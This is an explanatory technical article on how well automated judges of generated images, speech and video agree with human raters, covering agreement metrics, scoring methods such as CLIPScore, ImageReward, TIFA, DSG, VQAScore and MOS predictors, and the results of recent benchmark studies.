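# How reliable are automated judges of generated images, speech and video?

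## Automated judges and how agreement with people is measured

An automated judge is a model used in place of a panel of people to score or compare images, recordings or videos made by another model, the generator. Some judges are general-purpose models. Vision-language models take text and images, and often video frames, and answer in text. Audio-language models do the same with sound. Other judges are smaller networks, called learned scorers, that developers train on human ratings to output a single number. A judge can work pointwise, scoring one output alone, or pairwise, choosing the better of two.

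Quality covers several things, which people usually rate separately. In *ImagenWorld* (Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026), three annotators rated each image from 1 to 5 on how well it follows the instruction, how attractive it looks, whether its contents make sense together (a chart titled "growth" should not slope downwards) and whether it has visible flaws such as extra limbs or garbled lettering. For speech, *Position* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists naturalness, intelligibility, likeness to the target speaker and prosody, which is the rhythm and melody of a voice. A recording's mean opinion score, or MOS, is the average of listeners' ratings on a five-point scale. For video, *VGA-BenchV2* (2026) covers aesthetics, the match between footage and text, and how plausible the footage looks. A judge may do well on one criterion and badly on another, so a figure for agreement is hard to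 interpret without knowing which criterion it refers to.

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. For *CodecMOS-Accent*, Huang, Sanders and Cooper (2026) recruited 25 listeners to compare 24 speech systems. Each listener rated 784 samples, but the resulting 19,600 annotations came to fewer than five per sample. Adding another system would mean bringing the listeners back. Yang and colleagues point out that human ratings are also noisy, because they vary with playback equipment and the listener's mood, and that they cluster near the top of the scale now that synthetic speech is good. For text comparisons, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that a model's verdict costs orders of magnitude less than a person's.

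### What people use judges for

The most familiar use of automated judges is ranking generators. In *DRAMA-Eval*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an audio-language model a generated scene and the real recording of the same script, and ask which is better without saying which is real. They repeat the question with the order reversed. They count each win as one and each tie as a half, then rank the generators by win rate over all comparisons.

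A generator can also use a judge to pick the best-scoring of several candidates, or to revise a draft until it passes. In *SciGen-Verifier*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a judge for scientific drawings that gives a pass or fail, explains the fault (such as a circuit drawn in series when the question asked for parallel) and writes an editing instruction for the next attempt.

The remaining use of a judge is to provide a training reward, and a judge used this way is called a reward model. In *Lens* (2026), the language model GPT-4.1-mini receives a generated image with one written criterion and returns 1 or 0, and training pushes the image generator towards outputs that score 1. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) does much the same with scores from 0 to 10. A judge built for measurement can also be used for training. For example, *VGA-BenchV2* offers the aesthetic scorer from its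 own benchmark as a reward for video generators.

These uses differ in how much a judge's mistakes affect them. A ranking averages thousands of verdicts, so it can be accurate even if many are wrong, provided the mistakes cancel out. Selection and training both rely on single verdicts. Training also moves the generator towards whatever the judge scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake.

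### Measures of agreement

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the output that people picked. Random guessing gets 50%. Accuracy depends heavily on how different the two outputs are, so a result from easy pairs does not carry over to close ones. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which compares reconstructions of scientific figures, the judge matched 72.4% of decisive human choices overall. It matched about half when its scores for the two outputs were within two points of each other, and 87.0% when they were more than ten points apart.

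Raw agreement has another weakness, which appears when one answer dominates. Suppose people look at 100 images and pass 90, and a judge also passes 90, as follows:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| People fail | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two agree on 84 images, which sounds respectable. But two raters who each passed 90% of the images at random would both pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1), and so would agree on 82% without looking at anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

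κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The low figure is fair because the judge caught two of the ten images that people rejected. A judge that passed every image would have higher raw agreement, 90% instead of 84%, but a kappa of zero.

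A judge that agrees with people about 85% of the time may be useful or nearly useless. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used panels of models to detect cultural values in generated images. On one value, the avoidance of uncertainty, one of its two procedures agreed with the human majority on 88.3% of judgments, but with a kappa of only 0.20. In 104 of the 106 agreements, both sides had found nothing, and the procedure found the value in only 2 of the 16 cases where people did. The other procedure, measured over all the values together, agreed less often (84.2%) but had a much higher kappa, 0.65. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which used yes-or-no checklists about images, the best judge agreed with the majority of five annotators 85.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 59%.

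When each side wins about half of the pairwise choices, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the accuracy minus one. An accuracy of 70% therefore gives a kappa of 0.4.

When the verdicts are scores, agreement is measured with correlations. Spearman's correlation compares the ranking of the items by human score with their ranking by the judge's score. With n items and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks; 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how closely the relationship between the two sets follows a straight line. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the two raters order alike minus the share that they order oppositely. None of the three depends on the overall level of the scores, so a judge that gave every recording half a point too much could still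 have a perfect correlation.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is suitable when people give a pass or fail and the judge gives a number. It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen output that people passed above a randomly chosen output that they failed, with ties counting half. A judge that scores at random would be expected to get 0.5. AUROC is calculated without choosing a cut-off, so a judge with a good AUROC can still pass far too many outputs if its user sets the cut-off too low.

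### Single outputs and whole generators

Item-level agreement is how often a judge and people give the same verdict on a single output or pair. System-level agreement is how closely the judge's ranking of whole generators matches the human ranking. The two can differ widely. Huang and colleagues compared UTMOS, a learned scorer that estimates the mean opinion score from the audio, with their listeners' ratings of naturalness, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.65 for individual recordings and 0.96 for systems.

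A little arithmetic explains how this happens. Say people prefer generator A's image to generator B's on 60% of prompts, and a judge picks the better image 70% of the time, whichever generator made it. The judge will report a win for A on

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%

of prompts. Over 1,000 prompts the standard error of that figure is about 1.6 points, so 54% lies about two and a half standard errors above an even split. The ranking survives even though the judge got some 300 prompts wrong. In general, for a judge that errs at the same rate e in both directions,

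observed = e + (1 − 2e) × true

Errors of this kind pull every result towards 50% but not past it. Here, they have shrunk A's true margin over an even split from 10 points to 4. To establish the same lead with the same confidence, an evaluator needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many prompts, or about six times as many when e is 0.3.

Suppose the judge is instead biased toward B, and is right 65% of the time when A's image is better and 75% of the time when B's is. A's reported share drops by five points, to 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 49%, which puts B ahead. Pairwise accuracy falls only from 70% to 69%, so an item-level check would probably miss the change. More prompts do not help, because they average out random error but not systematic bias. At 1,000 prompts, 49% is a near-tie, but at 100,000 the standard error is under 0.2 points and the wrong ranking looks certain.

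*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for unequal error rates. If a judge accepts a fraction q₁ of the outputs that people accept, and rejects a fraction q₀ of those that people reject, then observed pass rate = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × true pass rate + (1 − q₀). Anyone who knows q₁ and q₀ can solve this for the true rate. If q₁ and q₀ are the same for every generator and add up to more than 1, a higher true rate gives a higher observed rate, so leniency alone does not change how generators rank. The ranking can be wrong when the error rates differ between generators.

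In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) measured how well automated judges agree with people on individual items and on the ranking of systems, though only for text. They had five language models re-judge 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. Item-level agreement with the voters was low for every judge, with kappas from 0.05 to 0.30, but the Spearman correlation with the human ranking of nine chatbots ranged from 0.22 to 0.97. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a kappa of 0.30, needed only 25 verdicts per chatbot pair to reproduce the voters' preference reliably on 22 of the 23 pairs where that preference was clear. GPT-6 Luna failed to do so on 16 of the 23, even with 100 verdicts per pair.

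Han and Kim had predicted that rankings would hold up despite weak item-level agreement, with a median Kendall's tau above 0.8, but the median was 0.67. A judge with weak item-level agreement can therefore still produce a sound ranking, but it may not. The correlations also could not show which judges were biased, because with only nine chatbots, every correlation was also consistent with purely random mistakes. The bias appeared only when Han and Kim sorted the verdicts by the company behind each chatbot. Compared with the voters' choices, Luna's verdicts strongly favoured Anthropic's models.

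A high system-level correlation can also be due largely to wide differences in quality among the systems tested. The systems in Huang and colleagues' test ranged in naturalness from 1.36 to 4.43, and telling those extremes apart takes little precision. Near the top, UTMOS gave Llasa-1B and CosyVoice 2 almost identical scores, with Llasa-1B slightly higher, while listeners rated CosyVoice 2 higher by 0.19 points. *What Comes Next?* (2026), which compares panels of judges over 32 configurations of generators, likewise finds better support for the broad ranking than for the order of close rivals. For this reason, *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences* (2026) replaces correlation with a check of whether predicted scores and listeners' scores favour the same system in each pair of speech-enhancement systems, which is closer to what a buyer or developer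 wants to know.

### The human ceiling

People disagree with each other, which limits what a judge's agreement with them can show. The level of agreement between two people on the same items is called the human ceiling, and a judge's agreement with people has to be compared with it.

In *SpeechCritic* (2026), three raters heard an English utterance and two candidate versions in another language, and chose the better version. In the English–Spanish test set, they were unanimous on 136 pairs and split two to one on 156. Any two raters agree on all of the unanimous pairs and on average a third of the split ones, so one rater matches another (136 + 52) / 292 = 64% of the time. A judge that always sided with the majority would match every vote on the unanimous pairs and two-thirds of the votes on the split ones, or 82% of all votes, which is the highest score any judge could get against the individual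 votes.

The flawless judge's 82% is well above the 64% that people reach with each other, so "ceiling" is a slightly misleading word. A judge can exceed it while still making plenty of mistakes, because one rater's vote reflects only that person's quirks and slips, while a comparison between two raters reflects both people's. *ReFigBench* found that the judge matched 72.4% of human choices while annotators matched each other on 59.1%, but this is not evidence that the judge has better taste than the annotators. The human figure also rests on just 154 pairs.

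Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Beyond correlation* that similar overall agreement scores can hide large differences on subsets of items. In one of their text datasets, each item has five human labels for whether one sentence follows from another. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that allows any number of raters. Over all items, people agreed with each other at 0.70 and the judge agreed with the human majority at 0.72. On the most contested items, the judge appeared to do far better than people, at 0.37 against 0.04. On the 58% of items where all five people gave the same label, the human figure is 1.00 by construction, but the judge reached only 0.83 because it sometimes gave a different label. Its higher score on the contested items offset this shortfall in the overall figure.

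Chance correction does not solve this. Elangovan and colleagues note that chance-corrected measures assume interchangeable raters who make random errors, whereas a model tends to repeat the same error. When models are checked against one another, repeated errors can look like reliability. Lyu and colleagues asked which of two images expressed a given value more strongly. Their three automated judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.55, compared with 0.30 among the human annotators, but the judges' majority agreed with the human majority at only 0.15.

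When each item has only one human vote, it can be impossible to tell why a judge and the voter disagree. In Han and Kim's data, three judges from different companies all contradicted the voter on 15.8% of the pairs where each gave a clear verdict, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have made a choice that most readers would reject. Over whole chatbot pairs, where individual voters' mistakes average out, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23, which suggests that noisy votes explain a good part of the shared disagreement. Several votes on each item would be needed to confirm this.

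## How judges turn images and recordings into scores

How closely a judge's scores match human judgments depends partly on the scoring method. Some judges compare two lists of numbers, some answer questions about an image, and some give a mark out of ten. Each method discards information, which limits the faults it can detect.

### Similarity between image and text

CLIPScore is the oldest of these methods still in common use. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it to grade captions written for existing pictures, and other researchers later used it to grade images generated from prompts. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. One network turns a 224-by-224-pixel image into a vector of 512 numbers, and the other does the same for a text. Training made the vectors of matching images and captions similar and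 those of mismatched ones dissimilar. The score uses the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0)

In practice the cosines fell between about 0 and 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 stretches the scores to a range of about 0 to 1. The method can score roughly 4,000 pairs a minute on a consumer graphics card.

Encoding a whole prompt as one vector loses much of its grammar. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that CLIP's text encoder can act as a "bag of words" and confuse a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse. CLIPScore is much better at detecting a wrong object. Hessel and colleagues tested it on a sample of captions in which other researchers had swapped one noun phrase for a plausible but false one, and it scored the true caption higher 87.2% of the time. It does far worse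 on Winoground, which involves matching two images with two easily confused captions. Lin and colleagues report that CLIPScore got every match right on 7.8% of items, compared with 16.7% for random guessing and 85.5% for people.

CLIP also cuts off long prompts, because it processes only the first 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *GenEval 2*). The scores are also hard to compare across styles. According to *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a CLIPScore of 0.3 is low for a realistic image but high for pixel art. Even so, influential work on image and video generation has kept using CLIPScore (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2026, *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators*).

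### Scorers trained on human choices

CLIP learned which captions go with which images, but not which images people like. In 2023 several groups set out to add this by training scorers on human choices. For Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, annotators ranked between four and nine images made from the same prompt. A ranking of nine images without ties contains 36 pairs, and the whole collection came to 136,892. The ImageReward network combines features of the image and the prompt and outputs a single number, r. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is for each pair

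loss = −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The winner is the image that the annotator ranked higher, so the difference in brackets is the lead that the scorer gives it. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts that lead into a probability that a person would prefer the winner. Taking the negative logarithm turns the probability into a penalty, which is near zero when the scorer was confident and right, and large when it was confident and wrong:

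| Lead given to the winner | Predicted probability that it wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 |

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every image made from one prompt would leave every probability unchanged, so the loss does not define what a score of zero means or make scores for different prompts comparable. The labels also don't record the reason for each choice, so a label is the same whether the losing image had an extra limb or just duller colours.

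PickScore, introduced in *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), uses essentially the same loss but allows ties, with a target probability of 50%. Its score is the product of CLIP's image and text vectors, after further training on 583,747 choices by users of a web app who had written the prompts themselves. PickScore predicted such users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the users had in mind, so the result shows only that PickScore predicts a stranger's preference slightly better than another person does. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore sometimes picks a more attractive image over one that follows the prompt more faithfully.

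People agree much more often on some pairs than on others. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, trained the scorer HPSv2 on 645,090 human choices. In their test set, annotators agreed with each other 93.1% of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the older generator GLIDE, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing images from two versions of Stable Diffusion. The basic Bradley-Terry loss treats every label as equally reliable, and it heavily penalizes a scorer for clearly preferring the other image, even when the label is wrong.

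*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by predicting a range of plausible scores for each image, described by a mean and a spread, and averaging the sigmoid over those ranges. If two images' mean scores differ by 2 and there is no spread, the higher-scoring image has an 88% chance of winning. If each score instead has a standard deviation of 2, that chance falls to about 73%, and the loss from a wrong label falls from 2.1 to about 1.3. HPSv3 also replaces CLIP with a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, and its 1.17 million comparisons include high-quality photographs as well as generated images. Of the pairs annotated for the project, Ma and colleagues kept only those with more than 95% confidence among annotators, so HPSv3 learned mostly from clear choices.

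The Bradley-Terry loss remains a standard way to train a judge that outputs one number. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied it in *BaseReward* to judges of written answers about images. They preferred this design to judges that write out their reasoning because it is simpler and needs less computation when used as a training reward, though it does not explain its scores.

### Asking questions about the prompt

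A judge can also check an image against its prompt piece by piece. Kamath and colleagues, for example, divide the prompt "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" into five parts: three, pink, pigs, jumping over and sheep. If a generator draws this scene correctly except that there are only two pigs, the image fails on "three" and passes on the other four parts.

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has a language model write two questions about each part of the prompt. For the number of pigs, these would be "Are there three pigs?" and "How many pigs are there?" A separate model answers each question from the prompt alone, and TIFA drops the questions that this model doesn't answer as expected. A vision model then answers the remaining questions from the image, and the score is the share it answers as expected. If the prompt has five parts and the image's only error is a missing pig, two of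 the ten answers are wrong and the score is 0.8. If the filter had removed four questions about the other parts, the same image would score 0.67, because the pig count would account for two of the six remaining questions.

Cho and colleagues designed DSG (Davidsonian Scene Graph) to make the questions more consistent. Each question asks about one fact, and DSG avoids duplicates. The example gives five questions: whether there are pigs, whether there are three, whether they are pink, whether there is a sheep, and whether the pigs are jumping over it. Only the second gets the wrong answer, so the score is 0.8. DSG also records which questions depend on others, because vision models sometimes report that an object is absent and then describe its colour. If the sheep were missing, DSG would skip the question about jumping over it. Experts who checked the questions for 30 prompts judged 97.5%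 of DSG's to be unique, compared with 65.4% of TIFA's.

Both methods show a developer what went wrong, but they give every part equal weight. Drawing two pigs instead of three lowers the score as much as drawing brown pigs instead of pink ones. An image with two pigs would still score 0.8, which looks good, but anyone who needs exactly three would reject it. With expanded prompts, human checks on GenEval 2 found that the generator Qwen-Image got 85.3% of individual parts right, but got every part right in only 35.8% of images. Splitting a prompt can also lose its meaning. For a prompt about one person talking happily on the phone while another sits angrily, Lin and colleagues found that DSG produced questions such as "is the someone happy?"

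Lin and colleagues proposed VQAScore as a simpler alternative. It puts the whole prompt into one question: *Does this figure show "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep"? Please answer yes or no.* A vision-language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token, and VQAScore is the probability of "Yes". The method therefore works only with models that make these probabilities available.

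The missing pig does not lower this score by a fixed amount. If the model detects the miscount, the probability of "Yes" might fall from 0.95 to 0.10, and if it does not, the score might stay at 0.90. A score of 0.10 means that the model would probably answer "No", not that the image is 10% correct, and it does not identify the count as the problem. For video, Lin and colleagues averaged the score over sampled frames. That average is the same whatever order the frames come in, so it cannot distinguish pigs jumping forwards from pigs jumping backwards.

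Neither approach is always better. Kamath and colleagues tested both with the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and counted an image as correct only if people had passed every part. VQAScore had an AUROC of 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. Chen and colleagues found a larger gap on 800 images that people had rated from 1 to 5. With the same Qwen model, Spearman's correlation with the ratings was 0.70 for VQAScore and 0.60 for separate questions, but with another model, Molmo, it was 0.54 for VQAScore and 0.59 for separate questions. CLIPScore's was 0.28. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of approach, as VQAScore's correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 across five models. The images came from old generators, including minDALL-E and early versions of Stable Diffusion, so these figures may not hold for current ones. Chen and colleagues chose VQAScore for their evaluation system in 2026, partly because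 it needs only one pass through the model for each image.

### Prompted ratings and pairwise choices

The most flexible method is to ask a general-purpose model to write its judgment as text. For a pointwise rating, the judge receives the image, the prompt and a description of the scale, and writes a number, often with an explanation. This can cover any criterion an evaluator can describe, and the explanation may mention specific errors, such as the absence of a pig that the prompt asked for. But no rule sets how many points to deduct for a missing pig. Because text generation is usually partly random, the same image might get 7 on one run and 8 on the next.

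In pairwise judging, an image with two pigs instead of three should lose to one that has all three and is otherwise just as good. The result doesn't show how much better the winner was, so a missing pig can lead to the same loss as a missing sheep. If both images have two pigs, the mistake doesn't affect the result, and the judge chooses based on something else, such as the lighting.

Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GenArena*, compared the two methods by running the same judges both ways and checking them against human choices. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, did better with pairwise judging on all five tests:

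| Test | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench, image generation | 49.1% | 60.5% |
| GenAI-Bench, image editing | 73.4% | 83.9% |
| EditScore-Bench, image editing | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| GenAI-Bench, video | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench, video | 57.0% | 61.5% |

The one exception among the judges tested was UnifiedReward, a version of the same model with extra training as a scorer. On EditScore-Bench it fell from 75.0% with pointwise scores to 73.3% with pairwise choices, and it gained much less than the ordinary model on the other image tests. This may be because its extra training had already given it a fairly steady scoring scale.

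A judge whose standard shifts between calls would explain much of the weakness of pointwise scores. Suppose one image deserves 7.4 and another 7.0, but the standard shifts by up to half a point. If the judge is harsh on the better image and lenient on the worse one, they could get 6.9 and 7.5, which reverses their order. In a pairwise call, the judge sees both images at once, so any shift affects both and the better image stays ahead. Rounding can also hide the difference, since a judge that writes whole numbers would give both images a 7.

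Li and colleagues tested how consistent judges are by repeating each judgment five times. On GenAI-Bench, agreement between the runs (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.73 for pointwise scores and 0.86 for pairwise choices. On the editing benchmark GEdit-Bench, it was 0.52 for pointwise scores and only 0.66 for pairwise choices, so a pairwise judge can still contradict itself fairly often.

A judge's accuracy also depends on whether it may declare a tie. When Li and colleagues allowed ties, the judge declared them on nearly 40% of the pairs where people had a clear preference, and its accuracy on those pairs was 54.9%. Forcing it to choose raised that to 83.9%. *GenArena* therefore requires the judge to pick a winner each time. It has the judge compare each pair twice, with the images in opposite orders, and counts conflicting answers as a tie. This reduces the effect of any preference for the first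 or second position.

Larger judges agreed with people more often. On human choices between edited images, an 8-bit compressed version of Qwen3-VL-32B reached 68.0% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for the 4B model. The standard 32B version scored nearly the same, at 67.6%. If people chose each side about equally often, 68.0% accuracy corresponds to a kappa of 0.36, so even this judge is often wrong about a single pair.

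*GenArena* ranks generators from these choices using the Elo system from chess, which is the Bradley-Terry model applied here to generators instead of images. A generator rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. *GenArena*'s ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with LMArena's, which is based on public votes, compared with 0.36 for a ranking from pointwise scores. This is weaker evidence for pairwise judging than the accuracy figures because it covers only seven generators and the two methods used different judges. GPT-4.1 gave most of the pointwise scores, while Qwen3-VL-8B made the pairwise choices.

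Pairwise judging also requires more calls to the judge. Comparing every pair among 14 generators in both orders takes 182 calls per prompt, whereas pointwise scoring takes 14. A pairwise judge also always picks a winner, even when both images are unusable, so a developer who wants to know whether an image is good enough still needs an absolute standard.

### Predicting listeners' ratings of speech

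For speech, the most common judges are mean opinion score (MOS) predictors, which estimate the average rating listeners would give. MOSNet, from 2019, learned to do this from spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time. Most later predictors start from a speech encoder such as wav2vec 2.0, a network that has learned the patterns of speech from large amounts of unlabelled audio.

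In the simplest design, the encoder turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, about 50 for each second. A pooling step averages them into a single vector, h, and a linear head converts that vector into a rating:

predicted MOS = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Developers adjust the weights w and the constant b, and usually the encoder too, until the predictions are close to listeners' average ratings. *UTMOS* (2022) introduced a scorer of the same name for the VoiceMOS Challenge, a competition to predict such ratings. The full entry combined a neural network with several other machine-learning methods. According to *SAMOS* (2024), people now widely use the network alone, without the text as input. A judge that receives only audio cannot check whether the speaker said the right words, so a fluent recording that leaves out a sentence may still score well.

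Averaging loses information in two places. A click lasting a tenth of a second affects only about five of the 500 vectors in a ten-second recording, so averaging the vectors can dilute it. Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement between listeners. A recording rated 3, 3, 3 and 3 has the same target score as one rated 1, 5, 1 and 5.

Learned scorers for speech can also compare recordings in pairs. *Neural Networks for Text-to-Speech Evaluation* (Trofimenko, Kocharyan and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuralSBS, whose formula guarantees that swapping the two recordings exactly reverses the verdict. It matched listeners' preferences on 73.7% of pairs. Most of its mistakes were on pairs whose mean opinion scores differed by less than 0.3, where people also agree little better than chance. It also missed short, quiet clicks, and Trofimenko and colleagues attribute this failure to the encoder.

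They also compared UTMOS with their own MOS predictor, WhisperBert, which uses the transcript as well as the audio. UTMOS was better at telling good systems from bad, with a Pearson correlation of 0.84 against 0.57. WhisperBert's scores were closer to the actual ratings, with a mean squared error of 0.16 against 0.24, perhaps because it was trained on ratings from the same collection. UTMOS therefore seems better for ranking systems, and WhisperBert for checking whether a recording meets a fixed standard.

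Prompted audio-language models did poorly in the same study. Trofimenko and colleagues made a distorted copy of each of 1,000 clean recordings. Qwen-Audio-Chat picked the better recording in 76% of pairs, while the specialised speech scorers reached 99.8%. The scorers may have had an advantage, because their training included recordings with added noise, gaps and echoes. A related model, Qwen2-Audio, was right on only 31.25% of absolute ratings. The two Qwen results can't fairly be used to compare pointwise with pairwise judging, because the models differ and guessing succeeds more often with only two options. Both models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current audio-language models would do.

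## Agreement with people on generated images

Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how well automated judges match people on images. In some, a vision-language model does as well as a human rater, while in others it makes nearly three times as many mistakes. The studies use different judges and also ask different questions. People disagree with each other more when a question is vague, which makes it easier for a judge to look as good as a human rater.

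### Ratings on a five-point scale

The most favourable result comes from Sani and colleagues, who collected ratings for 14 generators that create or edit images. They had Gemini-2.5-Flash, a vision-language model from Google, score the images on the same four criteria as their annotators. They then correlated each annotator's ratings with the average of the other two annotators' ratings, and compared the judge with pairs of annotators in the same way:

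| Criterion | One person with the others (Spearman) | Judge with people (Spearman) | Judge's average score minus people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.07 |
| Looks attractive | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Contents make sense together | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Free of visible defects | 0.64 | 0.59 | +0.06 |

The judge outperformed the typical annotator on three of the four criteria, but outperforming a single rater does not mean that it detected more in the images than the annotators did.

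Visible defects are the exception, because the judge agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Its scores were too high by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a quarter of a point on the original five-point scale. Sani and colleagues report that it was too lenient on unreadable text, glitches at boundaries and misaligned layouts, which annotators consistently marked down.

The judge also agreed least with people on images from the best generator, GPT-Image-1. For images made from text alone, its correlation with people's ratings was 0.39 for GPT-Image-1 and between 0.70 and 0.81 for the other nine generators. GPT-Image-1 had the lowest correlation in all six of the study's tasks, though it tied for lowest in one. Part of the reason is that nearly all of its images were good, so people's overall ratings of them varied little. Those ratings had a standard deviation of only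 0.10, compared with 0.15 to 0.29 for the other generators, and correlations tend to be lower when ratings vary less. Annotators also agreed with each other less about these images.

That explanation does not cover every task. When the generators had to edit one picture to match another, annotators agreed with each other about as much on GPT-Image-1's results (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63) as on the other generators' (0.56 to 0.66). But the judge's correlation with the annotators was only 0.46 for GPT-Image-1, compared with 0.60 to 0.72 for the others. People apparently saw differences in this task that the judge missed.

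### Yes-or-no questions

People agree with each other more when the questions are specific, and automated judges then compare less well with them. *MDMR-Bench* tests images that combine elements from several reference pictures, such as a person from one and an outfit from another. Five annotators and four judges answered 5,924 yes-or-no questions about 800 images from four generators. Agreement among the annotators reached an alpha of 0.88, well above the 0.51 to 0.78 that Sani and colleagues found for ratings. Gemini-3-Pro, the best judge on most measures, reached a kappa of 0.64 with the human majority, and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B reached 0.47.

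Gemini-3-Pro agreed with people on 85.3% of answers, with a kappa of 0.64. If the judge and the people said "yes" equally often, these figures imply that about 71% of the answers were "yes". They probably did, because the judge's kappa and Pearson correlation are almost identical, which happens with yes-or-no answers only when the two rates are close. Wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers would then be equally common, so the judge would have rejected roughly 10% of what people accepted and accepted roughly 25% of what they rejected.

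*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that two automated judges agreed with the majority of human annotators less often than individual annotators did. The study sampled 1,200 cases from ten generators, each pairing an image with one requirement from its prompt. Five annotators decided whether the image met the requirement, without knowing which generator had made it. Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with their majority 86% of the time (kappa 0.53), and GPT-5.6 agreed 87% of the time (kappa 0.56). Individual annotators agreed with the majority of the other four 94.8% of the time (kappa 0.78).

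Gemini's raw agreement is almost the same in both studies, but its kappa is lower in this one. People accepted 83% of the cases here, compared with about 71% of the checklist items in *MDMR-Bench*, so more of the agreement would be expected by chance.

People rejected only 208 of the 1,200 cases, and the judges missed many of those:

| Judge | Wrongly accepted, of 208 | Wrongly rejected, of 992 |
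|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 68 (33%) | 88 (9%) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73 (35%) | 95 (10%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 128 (62%) | 160 (16%) |

Gemini wrongly accepted about a third of the faulty cases. Wang and colleagues describe it as moderately conservative because it wrongly rejected more cases than it wrongly accepted, but there were nearly five times as many good cases as faulty ones. The percentage of faulty cases accepted is therefore more useful than the counts to someone who wants to catch faults.

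Such a judge can still be useful as a filter, though it is much less useful as proof that a particular image is correct. If a developer kept only the cases that Gemini accepted, the share of unmet requirements would drop from 17% to under 8%, but the developer would also discard a tenth of the good cases.

Agreement also varied a little with the prompt. Gemini's kappa was 0.61 for short English prompts and 0.47 for long Chinese ones, but each figure is based on only 300 cases and their margins of error overlap.

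### Rankings of generators

The judges did far better at ranking generators than at judging individual cases. Gemini-2.5-Pro's and GPT-5.6's rankings of the ten generators each had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's ranking still reached 0.90, although the model accepted most of the cases that people rejected and had a kappa of only 0.21.

People accepted 61% of the cases from the weakest generator, SDXL, and 94% from the strongest, so the generators were easy to tell apart. Gemini's mistakes also largely cancelled out within each generator. If it had made them at the same rates for every generator, it would have accepted about 69% of SDXL's cases, but it accepted 60%, almost exactly the human figure. Its largest error was on FLUX.2-dev, where Gemini accepted 82.5% of cases and people accepted 87.5%. With 120 cases for each generator, that is a net difference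 of six verdicts, enough to move FLUX.2-dev from fourth place to sixth.

Sani and colleagues found a similar result when ranking ten text-to-image generators by average score. The judge's ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking. The main disagreement is over UNO, which people ranked fifth and the judge ranked eighth.

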